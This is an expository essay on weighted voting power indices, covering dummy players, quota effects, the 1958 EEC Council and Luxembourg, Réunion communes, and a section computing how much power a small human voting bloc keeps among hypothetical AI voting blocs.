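Raising the quota by one vote can take away all of a member's power. Under a 1963 agreement the European Economic Community lent money to Turkey, and if a member state objected to a loan, the six voted under the rule [67; 33, 33, 17, 8, 8, 1]. Béal and colleagues point out that Luxembourg's single vote had the same power as Italy's 17. Each was pivotal for 3 of the 32 coalitions of the other states: France with West Germany, and either of those two with the other three states. With a quota of 68, Luxembourg would have been pivotal only if the others had exactly 67 votes. No combination of their votes makes 67, so Luxembourg would have had no power.

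How much a new quota can change a party's Shapley-Shubik index depends on the party's rank by weight. A heavier party never has a lower index than a lighter one, and the indices add up to 1. The second heaviest party's index therefore can't exceed 1/2, the third heaviest's can't exceed 1/3, and so on. Since no index is below zero, a new quota can change these parties' indices by at most those amounts. The heaviest of n parties always has an index of at least 1/n, so a new quota can change its index by at most 1 − 1/n.

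The weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 reach all these limits. At a quota of 28, the three heaviest parties each have a veto and the other two are dummies, so the party with 4 votes has an index of 1/3. At a quota of 24, the two heaviest parties can pass a motion together and nothing passes without both, so the party with 4 votes has an index of zero. The heaviest party is a dictator at a quota of 16 and has an index of 1/5 at a quota of 31, where every party has a veto.

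### Finding dummies in a large body

A computer can easily check whether there is any quota at which a party would be a dummy. Once the weights are sorted, it needs only one comparison for each heavier party. Checking whether the party is a dummy at the quota in force can be much harder.

Detecting dummies is difficult because of its link to a well-known puzzle, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Any list with an even total, 2T, can be turned into a voting system by treating each number as a party's weight, adding a party with one vote, and setting the quota at T + 1. The new party is pivotal only if some of the other weights total exactly T, so it is a dummy exactly when the numbers cannot be divided equally. A method that quickly detected dummies in every case would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

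Choosing a quota to suit a particular party is similarly difficult. Boratyn and colleagues report in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) that testing whether a quota maximises or minimises a party's power is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in a large family that includes the number puzzle.

This seldom matters in practice because voting weights are usually small, and the puzzle is hard only when the numbers have many digits. A computer can start from a total of 0, add the parties one at a time and mark every total that becomes possible. With 100 parties and a quota of 10,000, this takes about a million steps, which is very little work for a computer. If the lightest party is not a dummy, no heavier party is either, so it makes sense to check the lightest first.

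Random sampling is less reliable for identifying dummies. Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014) note in *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* that power indices are hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate by sampling. An estimate can be very close to the true index and still fail to distinguish a dummy from a party that is pivotal for one coalition in a billion. Sampling can prove that a party is not a dummy by finding one coalition for which it is pivotal, but it cannot prove that a party is a dummy.

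### How common dummies are

Dummies like Luxembourg, Cilaos and North Hempstead may not be rare. In *On the likelihood of dummy players in weighted majority games*, Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2013) calculated how often dummies occur when there are few players and found the probability "surprisingly high".

Any such probability requires an assumption about the weights. A common choice, which Béal and colleagues also use, is to fix the total number of votes and treat every way of distributing them as equally likely. When the total is small, calculating the probability means counting lists of whole numbers. When it is large, only the shares matter, because multiplying all the weights and the quota by the same number changes nothing, as Mason and Parsley observe. The possible distributions then form a geometric shape, and the probability of a dummy is the fraction of that shape in which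 a dummy occurs.

For three parties the shape is a triangle. Let q be the quota as a share of the total, at least one half, and let r = 1 − q. A party with more than r has a veto, because the rest cannot reach the quota without it. Leaving dictators aside, there is a dummy exactly when two parties have more than r and the third does not. Two given parties both have more than r in a fraction (1 − 2r)² of the triangle. All three do in a fraction (1 − 3r)² if r is below one third, and never otherwise. Any of the three parties can be the dummy, so for r up to one third

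probability of a dummy but no dictator = 3 × [(1 − 2r)² − (1 − 3r)²]

For larger r, the last term drops out. Some party is a dictator in a fraction 3r² of the triangle, so dividing by 1 − 3r² gives the probability of a dummy among distributions without a dictator. The same approach works for four parties, with volumes in place of areas.

| Quota, as a share of all votes | Chance of a dummy, three parties | Chance of a dummy, four parties |
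|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 55% | 8% | 34% |
| 60% | 23% | 47% |
| Two-thirds | 50% | 52% |
| 75% | 69% | 57% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 46% | 65% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under simple majority, three parties always have equal power if none is a dictator, because any two can win. With four parties, the lightest is a dummy whenever the middle two together outweigh the heaviest and lightest combined. This is true of half of all weight distributions without a dictator. With five parties, the lightest is a dummy in 35/66 of them, or 53%.

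Unanimity eliminates the risk of a dummy because it gives every party a veto. Unless the quota is very close to unanimity, the risk is lowest under simple majority for three parties and at a quota of about 53.5% for four, though a third of the weight distributions for four parties still contain a dummy at that quota. The risk peaks at 70% for three parties, with a quota of about 77%, and at 68% for four, with a quota of about 86%. A high quota chosen to protect small parties could easily leave one of them with no power.

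Adding parties should eventually make dummies rare under simple majority, because each new party doubles the number of possible coalitions while the lightest party's weight shrinks much more slowly. If all distributions of votes are equally likely, the lightest of ten parties holds 1% of the votes on average, and the other nine can form 512 coalitions. The lightest of fifteen holds only 0.44% on average, but the other fourteen can form 16,384 coalitions, any of which might be a losing coalition that its votes would turn into a winning one. When the quota is near unanimity, dummies remain a risk at larger numbers of parties, because few coalitions come close to the quota.

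Even in a large body, a member with positive weight can have no power. Penrose argued that as a voting body grows, the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights. In *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, Lindner and Machover prove this for some special cases and conjecture that it holds much more widely, but it does not hold without conditions. Suppose 101 parties have two votes each and one party has a single vote. A majority is 102 of the 203 votes, so the party with one vote is a dummy for the same reason as Luxembourg. If one of the larger parties leaves, a majority is 101 of 201, and the party with one vote has the same power as each of the others. The same alternation occurs however many two-vote parties there are.

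### Whether all distributions are equally likely

The probabilities in the table depend on the assumption that all distributions of weight are equally likely, which produces very unequal bodies. Boratyn and colleagues derive formulas for the average weight of each party by rank, from largest to smallest. With four parties, the averages are about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, so a body with these weights has a dictator under simple majority. With three parties, three-quarters of all distributions have one.

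Boratyn and colleagues also study how each party's average power depends on the quota. When cases with a dictator are included, the lightest of three parties has an average Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1/8 under simple majority. This falls to 1/16 at a quota of 75% and rises to 1/4 under unanimity. The low point is close to the quota at which dummies are most common, which suggests that small parties are at risk at such quotas even when cases with a dictator are counted.

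Other assumptions give different results. Oren and colleagues model weights as the outcome of an election in which many voters each choose a party at random. If every party is equally popular, their weights end up nearly equal, and at most quotas their power is exactly equal. The exceptions are quotas very close to a whole multiple of the average party's weight, where slight differences in weight decide whether a given number of parties can reach the quota. If that multiple is small, the weakest party's expected Shapley-Shubik index is about half the average. This disadvantage almost disappears when the quota is near half the total weight. Dummies are therefore not typical among parties of nearly equal weight.

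In Oren and colleagues' other model, each party is at most half as popular as the one ranked just above it. The weights are then very likely to be "super-increasing", meaning that each party outweighs all the lighter ones combined. Every party except the heaviest then meets the condition for powerlessness, so each of them is a dummy at some quota. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the dummies are exactly the parties whose weight is less than the largest power of two that divides the quota. A quota of 20 is divisible by 4 but not by 8, so the parties with 2 votes and 1 vote are dummies, while a quota of 21 produces no dummies. At least one party is a dummy at seven of the fifteen quotas from 17 to 31.

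People choose real voting weights, so the weights are not random draws from any of these models. Governments round small shares up to a whole vote, give equal weights to members of different sizes and pick round numbers. Equal weights can protect a small party or, as with the 1958 Council, make it powerless. The general probabilities are therefore a reason to check a proposed rule for dummies, but they are a poor estimate of how many existing bodies contain one.

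Blancard and colleagues calculate every commune's power under simple majority in five authorities on Réunion, using the seats of 2008, 2014 and 2020. None of the fifteen cases, which have three to six communes each, contains a dummy. If all distributions were equally likely, we would expect a dummy in about half of the six cases with four or five communes. The sample is small and the cases are not independent, since the seats often changed little from one date to the next, but the results still suggest that the model exaggerates the risk here.

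French law partly explains it. No commune may hold more than half the seats in such an authority, and in five of the fifteen cases the largest commune held exactly half. It then needed only one more vote to pass a proposal, and any other commune could supply that vote. A commune with two delegates therefore had as much power as one with 19. The rule keeps small communes from being dummies but reduces the power of medium-sized ones.

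Under a higher quota of two-thirds, two of the five authorities would have had dummies in 2020. In the authority with 24, 19, 3 and 2 delegates, the two largest communes would have had equal power and the two smallest would have lost all of theirs. In the Civis, Cilaos would again have had no power. It now had two of the 70 delegates, and the quota would have been 47. Its votes could have changed the result only if the other communes in favour had 45 or 46 votes between them, but their possible totals jump from 43 to 47.

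## A small human share among AI blocs

Humans with a small share of the votes could be as powerless as Cilaos would be under a two-thirds rule. Suppose AI blocs hold most of the votes in a decision-making body, and humans hold the remaining share, h, and vote as a single bloc. Humans then have some power only if the combined votes of some group of AI blocs fall short of the quota q by h or less. This test doesn't cover whether any AI bloc would want to side with humans.

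The weights in these examples are invented. *InfluenceNet* (2025) also combines AI and power indices, but it uses AI models to predict the indices.

### Equal AI blocs under simple majority

The test is easier under simple majority. The AI blocs split into two camps, one for a proposal and one against. If one camp leads by more than h, it has more than half of all the votes and wins whatever the humans do. If it leads by h or less, it needs the humans' votes for a majority. So the humans have power exactly when the AI blocs can split with a lead of h or less.

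An even number of equal blocs can divide exactly in half, so any human share has power. In [51; 50, 50, 1] humans are pivotal whenever the two AI blocs disagree, which gives them a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1/2. In [51; 25, 25, 25, 25, 1] they are pivotal when exactly two AI blocs are in favour, which is the case in 6 of the 16 possible coalitions of AI blocs. Any three of the five parties can pass a proposal, so the humans' one vote has as much power as an AI bloc's 25.

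A much larger share might add no power. In [51; 17, 17, 17, 17, 32], any three parties voting together still win and no two do, so humans with 32% of the votes have the same power as humans with 1%.

With an odd number of equal AI blocs, the closest possible division leaves one camp a whole bloc ahead. Humans therefore have power only if their share h is at least as large as one bloc's, which with m AI blocs means h ≥ 1/(m + 1). Below that, they are a dummy player. In [51; 26, 26, 26, 22], any two AI blocs have 52 votes and win, while one AI bloc with the humans has 48 and loses, so the humans' 22% never affects the outcome.

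Humans gain power suddenly at the threshold. If all four parties have 25 votes, any three can pass a proposal and the human measure is 3/8. In [51; 24, 24, 24, 28], humans can win with any one AI bloc, and their measure is 3/4. Going from 22 to 28 votes in a hundred takes humans from no power to three times the power of each AI bloc.

When humans hold 1% of the votes and fewer than 99 equal AI blocs share the rest, the humans' power depends on whether the number of blocs is odd or even. They are a dummy player if it is any odd number from 3 to 97. If it is an even number in that range, they have as much power as each AI bloc. Adding or removing one bloc can therefore give them this power or take it away.

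Lindner and Machover used this alternation as a counterexample to Penrose's claim about large bodies. Lindner (2008), in *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed*, calls such cases "atypical, contrived exceptions". They are atypical of bodies like the American Electoral College, where the states' weights vary widely. But a rule that gave every AI developer's system the same weight would create such a case, and equal weights are an obvious choice for whoever drafts the rule.

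### Unequal AI blocs

Moving a single vote between AI blocs can remove most of the humans' power. When four AI blocs have 25 votes each, all three ways of dividing them into two pairs produce a tie. In [51; 26, 25, 25, 24, 1], only one does, with 26 and 24 against 25 and 25. Humans are therefore pivotal for 2 coalitions instead of 6, and their measure falls from 6/16 to 2/16. The measure of the bloc that lost a vote also falls from 6/16 to 2/16, so it has no more power with 24 votes than the humans have with one. The bloc that gained a vote rises to 10/16.

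In [51; 30, 26, 25, 19, 1], the AI blocs cannot tie. Their closest division is 51 to 49, and the humans' single vote cannot overcome a lead of two, so the humans are a dummy. The AI bloc with 19 votes is also a dummy, because any two of the three largest blocs can win and no other pair can.

If there are three AI blocs and none has a majority, the closest division sets the largest against the other two. Humans have power only if the largest bloc's share is within h of half the total. If humans have 2 votes out of 100, the largest bloc must have 48, 49 or 50. In [51; 49, 30, 19, 2] it has 49, and the human measure is 1/4, the same as that of the bloc with 30 votes. If the largest bloc had 47 votes, the other two could win together without the humans, and if it had 51, it would be a dictator.

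Few divisions of weight fall inside such a narrow band. Suppose humans have 1% of the weight and every way of dividing the other 99% among three AI blocs is equally likely. The formula for the largest party's weight in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* implies that humans have power in about 3% of cases. In about 73%, one AI bloc is a dictator, and in the other 24%, the three AI blocs share all the power equally. Real weights would not follow this distribution, but humans would still rarely have power unless the distribution concentrated on near-ties.

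With two AI blocs, humans have power in even fewer cases. Humans with 1% of the vote have power only if the larger bloc has between 49.5% and 50%, and then all three parties have equal power. If the larger bloc has more than 50%, it is a dictator.

If one AI bloc is a dictator, the other AI blocs are as powerless as the humans. In [51; 51, 30, 18, 1], for example, the blocs with 30 and 18 votes are dummies too.

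### Higher quotas

Raising the quota makes a dictator less likely, but it seldom helps humans who hold a small share of the votes. Suppose three AI blocs have 33 votes each and humans have 1. The AI blocs can form totals of 0, 33, 66 and 99, and the humans' vote matters only if one of these totals is one short of the quota. Of the quotas from 51 to 100, only 67 and 100 give humans any power.

At a quota of 67 votes out of 100, any three of the four parties can pass a proposal, and humans have the same power as each AI bloc. At 66, any two AI blocs can pass a proposal alone. At every quota from 68 to 99, a proposal passes if and only if all three AI blocs support it. Even a near-consensus quota of 99 therefore gives each AI bloc a veto and leaves humans with no power.

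Humans had power only by chance, because a two-thirds majority of 100 votes happens to be 67. If the AI blocs had 35, 34 and 30 votes, their pairs would total 69, 65 and 64. The one human vote would decide the outcome only if a pair totaled 66, so the same two-thirds rule would leave humans powerless. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* describes the quota's effect on power as "highly erratic" when the weights are fixed.

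The number of AI blocs limits how many quotas can give humans power. If humans have one vote out of 100, they have power only when some group of AI blocs is exactly one vote short of the quota. Three AI blocs form eight groups, counting the empty one. Each group and the blocs outside it have 99 votes between them, so exactly half the groups have 50 or more. Humans can therefore have power at no more than 4 of the 50 quotas from 51 to 100. The limit is 8 quotas for four AI blocs, 16 for five and 32 for six. Humans can have power at all 50 quotas only if there are at least seven AI blocs, for example with 36, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 votes.

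Humans have a veto only if the AI blocs together cannot reach the quota, so the quota must be above 1 − h, where h is the human share of the vote. A 1% share needs a quota above 99%, and a 10% share needs one above 90%. Protecting humans this way also gives a veto to every AI bloc at least as large as the human bloc.

### Many unequal AI blocs

As the number of unequal AI blocs grows, they can usually form so many different totals that at least one falls in the humans' pivotal range. Humans are then rarely exact dummies, and the question becomes how often they are pivotal. This frequency has a simple approximation when the quota is near one half.

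1. Let the AI blocs have weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which add up to 1 − h. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure treats each as voting yes or no by an independent coin toss.
2. The AI votes in favour then have an average total of (1 − h)/2. Each bloc adds a²/4 to the variance, so the standard deviation σ is half the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
3. At a quota of one half, the humans' pivotal range runs from 1/2 − h to 1/2. Its midpoint is (1 − h)/2, exactly the average AI total.
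4. With many blocs, the total roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose height at the average is 1/(σ√(2π)). If the range is narrow compared with σ, the probability of landing in it is about its width, h, times this height.

Substituting for σ gives

PB(humans) ≈ h × √(2 / (π × Σa²))

where Σa² is the sum of the squared AI weights. Penrose published almost the same formula in 1952, with the party's own weight included in the sum. Lindner and Machover leave it out, which improves the approximation slightly.

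The formula can be accurate even for a fairly small body. Suppose twelve AI blocs have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 votes, and humans have 1. The total is 79 and a majority is 40, so humans are pivotal when the AI votes in favour come to exactly 39. This happens in 124 of the 4,096 ways the AI blocs can vote, or 3.0%, and the formula gives 3.1%.

Human power depends on how concentrated the AI weight is, which we can measure by the effective number of AI blocs. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the blocs' shares of the AI total, and it equals the actual number when all the blocs are the same size. If humans have 1% of the votes, the formula gives them a measure of about 2.5% when the effective number is 10, 3.6% when it is 20 and 8% when it is 100. Human power doubles when the effective number quadruples.

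By the same derivation, each AI bloc's measure of power is about its weight times nearly the same factor, so humans with 1% of the weight would have about a fifth of the power of an AI bloc with 5%. Penrose expected this proportionality between power and weight in large bodies, and later writers call it Penrose's limit theorem. Lindner's figures for the Electoral College come close to it. The smallest of its 51 blocs each have 3 of the 538 votes, or 0.56%, and 0.55% of the power when the Penrose-Banzhaf values are rescaled to add up to one. Lindner also proves a case of the theorem for bodies that allow abstention.

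The formula is reliable only under certain conditions, including that no AI bloc is too dominant. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, require the largest weight to be much smaller than the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose one AI bloc has 40 votes, 59 others have one each, and humans have one. The formula gives humans a measure of 2%, but their true measure is about one in 15 million, because the large bloc nearly always wins. Humans can change the outcome only if exactly 9 or 10 of the 59 small AI blocs vote with the large one, and on average about 30 do.

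The gaps between possible AI totals must also be small compared with h. If ten AI blocs have 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 votes and humans have 1, a majority is 56, so the human vote changes the outcome only when the AI total is 55. Every AI total is even, so humans are a dummy player, although the formula gives them 2%. Lindner and Machover's proof excludes such cases by assuming that the weights come from a finite list of whole numbers and that the weights which keep recurring as the body grows have no common factor.

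Equal blocs also violate this condition. For [51; 25, 25, 25, 25, 1], the formula gives 1.6%, but the true measure is 37.5%. Over 25 consecutive quotas around 51, the human measure is 37.5% at 51 and zero at the other 24, an average of 1.5%. In such cases the formula approximates human power averaged over nearby quotas, so it is of little use for a body with only one quota.

Human power also shrinks as the quota moves away from one half. Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculate that raising the quota from one half by one standard deviation, σ, multiplies every party's measure by about 0.61. With effectively 20 AI blocs and humans at 1%, the human measure falls from 3.6% at a quota of one half to 2.2% at 61%, 1.2% at two-thirds and 0.3% at 75%. AI blocs lose power too, because fewer proposals come close to passing. *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (Kurz, 2018) shows that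 when the quota is not one half, the ratio of powers need not approach the ratio of weights as the number of voters grows.

At a quota of one half, simulations in *L S Penrose's limit theorem: tests by simulation* supported Lindner and Machover's conjecture that the theorem almost always holds for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold* (Lindner and Owen, 2007) gives further counterexamples. For a particular body of AI blocs and humans, listing the totals is safer than trusting the approximation.

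### Why copies of one model count as one bloc

A developer can run thousands of copies of the same AI model. The copies share the same trained parameters, so they will tend to vote alike when they have the same instructions and information. If they always vote alike, they are a single party with their combined weight. If the formula counted each copy as a separate voter, humans would seem to have a good deal of power, but that power would depend on the copies splitting almost evenly, which never happens if they always vote alike.

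This greatly changes the result. Suppose AI copies have 9,900 votes, one each, humans have 100, and a majority is 5,001. The table shows human power for different numbers of models, assuming all copies of a model vote together.

| AI models | Copies of each | Penrose-Banzhaf measure of humans | Shapley-Shubik index of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,300 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,475 | 37.5% | 20% |
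| 10 | 990 | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| 11 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 100 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 9,900 | 1 | 68% | 1.0% |

In the last row, every AI voter tosses its own coin. The AI total is rarely far from 4,950, so humans acting together can usually decide the outcome. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz give a more extreme example in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*. One bloc has 3,200 votes, and 64,000 independent voters have one each. The bloc has less than 5% of the votes but a measure of about 0.999999.

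The Shapley-Shubik index gives a far lower figure for such a bloc. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports the limits for a single large voter with share w, under a 50% quota, as the number of small voters grows without end. The voter's rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf value approaches 1, while its Shapley-Shubik index approaches w/(1 − w), or 5% in Gafni and colleagues' example. The paper favours the Penrose-Banzhaf measure for its own subject, the International Monetary Fund. For AI voters, a Penrose-Banzhaf value near 1 is hard to believe because it depends on thousands of systems deciding independently.

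Copies may not always agree, because they may have different instructions or information and many models choose their outputs partly at random. But even weak agreement greatly reduces the effective number of voters. If n copies have equal weight and the correlation between any two of their votes is r, their total varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters with the same combined weight. For 3,300 copies with a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten independent voters.

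Voters form a bloc when they vote together, and sharing a model is only one cause of that. Two different models that follow the same owner's instructions also form one bloc, while copies of one model that faithfully carry out different people's instructions could form several blocs. Registering a bloc's copies as separate voters doesn't change which groups win, as long as the copies still vote together.

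Humans' power also depends on whether they vote together. Kurz describes voting bodies with an odd number of large equal blocs and many single-vote members. In one example, 23 blocs have 242 votes each and 2,662 members have one each, so the single-vote members hold 32% of the votes. If these members vote independently, each large bloc has over 1,500 times the power of a single member, although it has only 242 times the votes. If they were humans who always voted together, they would be pivotal for 98% of the possible coalitions of the large blocs. Treating humans as one bloc, as all these calculations do, can therefore overstate their power.

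The final table gives the Penrose-Banzhaf measures for the main examples, with the human weight last in each list.

| Rule | Human share of votes | Human power | Power of the strongest AI bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| [51; 50, 50, 1] | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| [51; 25, 25, 25, 25, 1] | 1% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| [51; 26, 25, 25, 24, 1] | 1% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| [51; 30, 26, 25, 19, 1] | 1% | 0 | 50% |
| [51; 26, 26, 26, 22] | 22% | 0 | 50% |
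| [51; 24, 24, 24, 28] | 28% | 75% | 25% |
| [51; 49, 30, 19, 2] | 2% | 25% | 75% |
| [51; 51, 30, 18, 1] | 1% | 0 | 100% |
| [67; 33, 33, 33, 1] | 1% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| [99; 33, 33, 33, 1] | 1% | 0 | 25% |
| [100; 33, 33, 33, 1] | 1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Quota 40; twelve AI blocs with 1 to 12 votes; humans 1 | 1.3% | 3.0% | about 39% |
| Quota 51; one AI bloc with 40 votes and 59 with 1; humans 1 | 1% | less than 0.00001% | almost 100% |

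## Influence without a pivotal vote

A Penrose-Banzhaf measure of zero means a party's own vote never changes whether a proposal passes. The party may still have influence by helping decide how an ally votes, bringing other parties into contact, or writing the proposal they vote on. Researchers have used all three to argue that Luxembourg mattered in the Council even under the twelve-vote rule.

### An alliance that votes as one

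Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (Benelux) were already close partners when they signed the Treaty of Rome. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* traces the partnership to an economic union between Belgium and Luxembourg in 1922 and a customs agreement among all three in 1944. The treaty allowed their regional union to continue. *Further reflections on the expediency and stability of alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2006) suggests that the three may also have agreed informally to act as an alliance in the Council. In its model, the Benelux states first take a majority vote among themselves and then cast all five of their votes for the winning side.

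The alliance turns the Council into the game [12; 5, 4, 4, 4], in which any three of the four parties can pass a proposal. The Benelux bloc is pivotal when exactly two of the three large states are in favour, which is true in 3 of the 8 ways those states can vote. Luxembourg decides how the bloc votes when Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which happens half the time if they vote by coin toss. Luxembourg's measure is therefore 3/8 × 1/2, or 3/16.

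Suppose, for example, that Germany, France and Belgium favour a proposal while Italy and the Netherlands oppose it. If Luxembourg is in favour, the Netherlands must vote yes, and the proposal passes with 13 votes. If Luxembourg is against, Belgium must vote no, and the proposal fails with only eight.

Belgium and the Netherlands each stay at 3/16. Belgium can no longer change the outcome when Luxembourg and the Netherlands both favour a proposal, because two large states then don't need its vote. But it can now change the outcome when Luxembourg is in favour and the Netherlands is against. Each large state rises from 5/16 to 3/8. Two large states used to need both Belgium and the Netherlands to pass a proposal, but now they need any two of the Benelux states. Of the 64 ways the six governments can divide, 20 now pass a proposal instead of 14.

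The Shapley-Shubik index gives a less favourable picture of the alliance, as Mayer's figures show.

| State | Penrose-Banzhaf, no alliance | Penrose-Banzhaf, alliance | Shapley-Shubik, no alliance | Shapley-Shubik, alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 5/16 | 6/16 | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 3/16 | 3/16 | 15% | 10% |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 3/16 | 0% | 10% |

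On this index, Luxembourg's whole gain comes from Belgium and the Netherlands. Those two countries had a reason to refuse the arrangement if the Council was dividing a fixed prize. If each state only wanted influence over whether proposals passed, they had no reason to object and nothing to gain.

The calculation also depends on the internal vote being binding. If the three voted together only when they already agreed, every state would vote as it would have without the alliance, and Luxembourg would still be a dummy. Luxembourg gains power only if Belgium or the Netherlands will vote against its own wishes after losing the internal vote. Neither Felsenthal and Machover nor Mayer cites evidence that the three governments ever accepted such an obligation. Their common institutions and frequent joint positions make some coordination very likely, but don't show that they were bound by an internal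 vote.

### Why partners might exclude a dummy

A dummy needs at least two partners to gain power without reducing any partner's power. Suppose it allies with one party whose measure of power is p. The pair's measure is still p, because the dummy's votes add nothing. If the partner keeps full control of how the pair votes, the dummy remains powerless. If the pair votes yes only when both agree, each has a measure of p/2, so the partner loses half its power. Humans would face the same problem if they were a dummy and allied with a single AI bloc.

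In a larger alliance, every member can gain. Felsenthal and Machover give the example [13; 5, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1], where the last party is a dummy because no combination of the others totals 12. The parties with three votes have a measure of 3/16 each. An alliance of those three and the dummy has ten votes, and nothing can pass without it. It wins if either large party joins, so it is pivotal for three of the four possible coalitions of the large parties.

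Suppose the alliance supports a proposal only when at least three of its four members do. Each member is then pivotal within the alliance when exactly two of the other three are in favour, which has a probability of 3/8. Multiplying by 3/4 gives every member 9/32, up from zero for the dummy and 6/32 for its partners.

The partners would do even better without the dummy. Together the three have nine votes, so they would still need only one large party to reach 13. If they decided by majority, each would be pivotal within the alliance half the time and have a measure of 3/8, or 12/32. The dummy's vote doesn't help the alliance in the Council, and it makes each partner pivotal within the alliance less often.

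The smaller alliance is not safe either. It would reduce the two large parties' measures from 7/16 to 1/4 each, and they could respond by inviting one of its members to join them. Those three would have exactly 13 votes, enough to pass anything, and each would have a measure of 1/2. Everyone else, including two of the dummy's former partners, would be powerless.

Ejecting the dummy does not always help. In [10; 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1], nothing passes unless all five larger parties agree, and each has a measure of 1/16. If four of them ally with the dummy and decide by majority, every member's measure rises to 3/16, and the measure of the party left out rises to 1/2. The four would also have 3/16 each without the dummy, so they have no reason to eject it. But any of the four could do better by leaving, since a party outside the alliance is pivotal more often than one inside it, and the remaining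 three would then prefer to continue without the dummy.

Felsenthal and Machover present these examples as a "what if" exercise about parties that care only about their Penrose-Banzhaf power. They doubt that such calculations explain government coalitions. In the 77 coalitions they re-examined, the largest party was a dictator in 51, and in another 19 at least one member lost power or became a dummy by joining. Only seven coalitions left every member at least as powerful as before. They think power may matter more in international organisations and company boards, where parties can choose whether to form an alliance, but alliances there are often tacit and hard to detect.

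### Credit for connecting others

Mayer also measures influence through communication, using the position value. Suppose pairs of parties make contact one at a time, in random order. Eventually a new link creates a group that has enough votes to win and whose members are all connected, directly or through one another. The two parties joined by that link split the credit equally. A party's position value is its average credit over all possible orders.

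The method can give a dummy a positive value. In [10; 7, 6, 2], A and B can pass a proposal together, and C's two votes never matter. The three possible links can form in six orders. In four of them, A and B link directly before C has connected them, so they split the credit equally. In the other two, A and B each link to C first. The second of these links connects A and B through C, so C gets half the credit. C's position value is therefore 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6, while A and B have 5/12 each.

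For a 1958 Council in which every pair of states can communicate, Mayer reports position values of 0.1983 for each large state, 0.1525 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0.1003 for Luxembourg. Luxembourg might receive credit, for instance, if France, Germany and Belgium agreed and reached the Netherlands through Luxembourg's minister.

Little about this result is specific to Luxembourg. As Mayer acknowledges, a dummy that can communicate with everyone always has a positive position value unless some party is a dictator. The value depends only on which coalitions win and who can talk to whom. If Luxembourg had held no votes, the winning coalitions would have been the same, and so would its position value of 0.1003. The position value is also defined on the assumption that connecting others brings influence, so it cannot be used as evidence for that assumption.

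It is also unclear why the other states would need an intermediary if they could speak directly. In the three-party example, C gets credit only because A and B happen to make direct contact last. A mediator is more useful when direct contact has broken down, as it had during the empty chair crisis of 1965–66. According to Mayer, Pierre Werner used his good personal relations with the other governments to keep them talking and proposed the compromise that ended the crisis. This episode is better evidence of Luxembourg's influence than the position value, although it does not show how much depended on Werner personally, on Luxembourg, or on its Council presidency.

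### The right to propose

A dummy may have more to gain from proposing than from voting. In the standard model of this kind of bargaining, from a 1989 paper by the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn, several parties have a fixed budget to divide. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. The process repeats, with a new random choice of proposer each time, until a proposal passes.

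Each party accepts any offer at least as large as the share it could expect if the proposal failed. Montero explains in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* that this expected share is what the proposer must offer to get the party's vote. The proposer finds the set of parties with enough votes whose expected shares have the smallest total, gives each of them its expected share, gives the others nothing and keeps the rest.

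In *The Paradox of New Members*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007) apply the model to the 1958 Council. They assume that each state is equally likely to propose and that delay does not reduce the value of the budget. Each large state can then expect 23.8% of the budget, Belgium and the Netherlands 11.9% each, and Luxembourg 4.8%.

Luxembourg's share comes entirely from its own proposals, because other states have no reason to offer Luxembourg anything for its vote when they propose. When Luxembourg proposes, its own vote still makes no difference, but it can offer the three large states 23.8% each, which secures the necessary 12 votes and leaves 28.6% for itself. Luxembourg has a one-in-six chance of proposing, so its expected share is a sixth of 28.6%, or 4.8%.

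A dummy can expect a positive share in this model whenever no party has a veto. When it proposes, it could choose any other party, k, with a positive expected share and offer every remaining party slightly more than that party's expected share. Those parties would all accept, and their votes would be enough because k has no veto. The dummy could then keep almost all of k's expected share on top of its own, so it always gains from proposing.

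This argument fails if some party has a veto. In [10; 7, 6, 2], nothing passes without both A and B. If delay doesn't shrink the budget, they can reject C's proposals until one of them gets to propose, so C can expect nothing. If each failed round shrinks the budget by a fifth, A and B will accept less than their expected shares when C proposes, to avoid the loss, and C keeps the difference. If all three are equally likely to propose, C can then expect 1/11 of the budget, or about 9%.

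The right to propose can outweigh any distribution of votes. Kalandrakis (2006) proves in *Proposal Rights and Political Power* that, under any voting rule, every possible division of the budget is the expected result of some rule for choosing proposers. In the extreme case where only Luxembourg could ever propose, the other states could expect nothing from a later round, so in the model they would have no reason to reject a proposal that gave Luxembourg the whole budget.

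Luxembourg's 4.8% therefore depends on how often it proposes. Montero notes that equal chances of proposing can give parties with few votes a disproportionately large share. If each state's chance were proportional to its votes, Luxembourg would propose once in 17 rounds on average, and the same method would give it 1/65 of the budget, about 1.5%.

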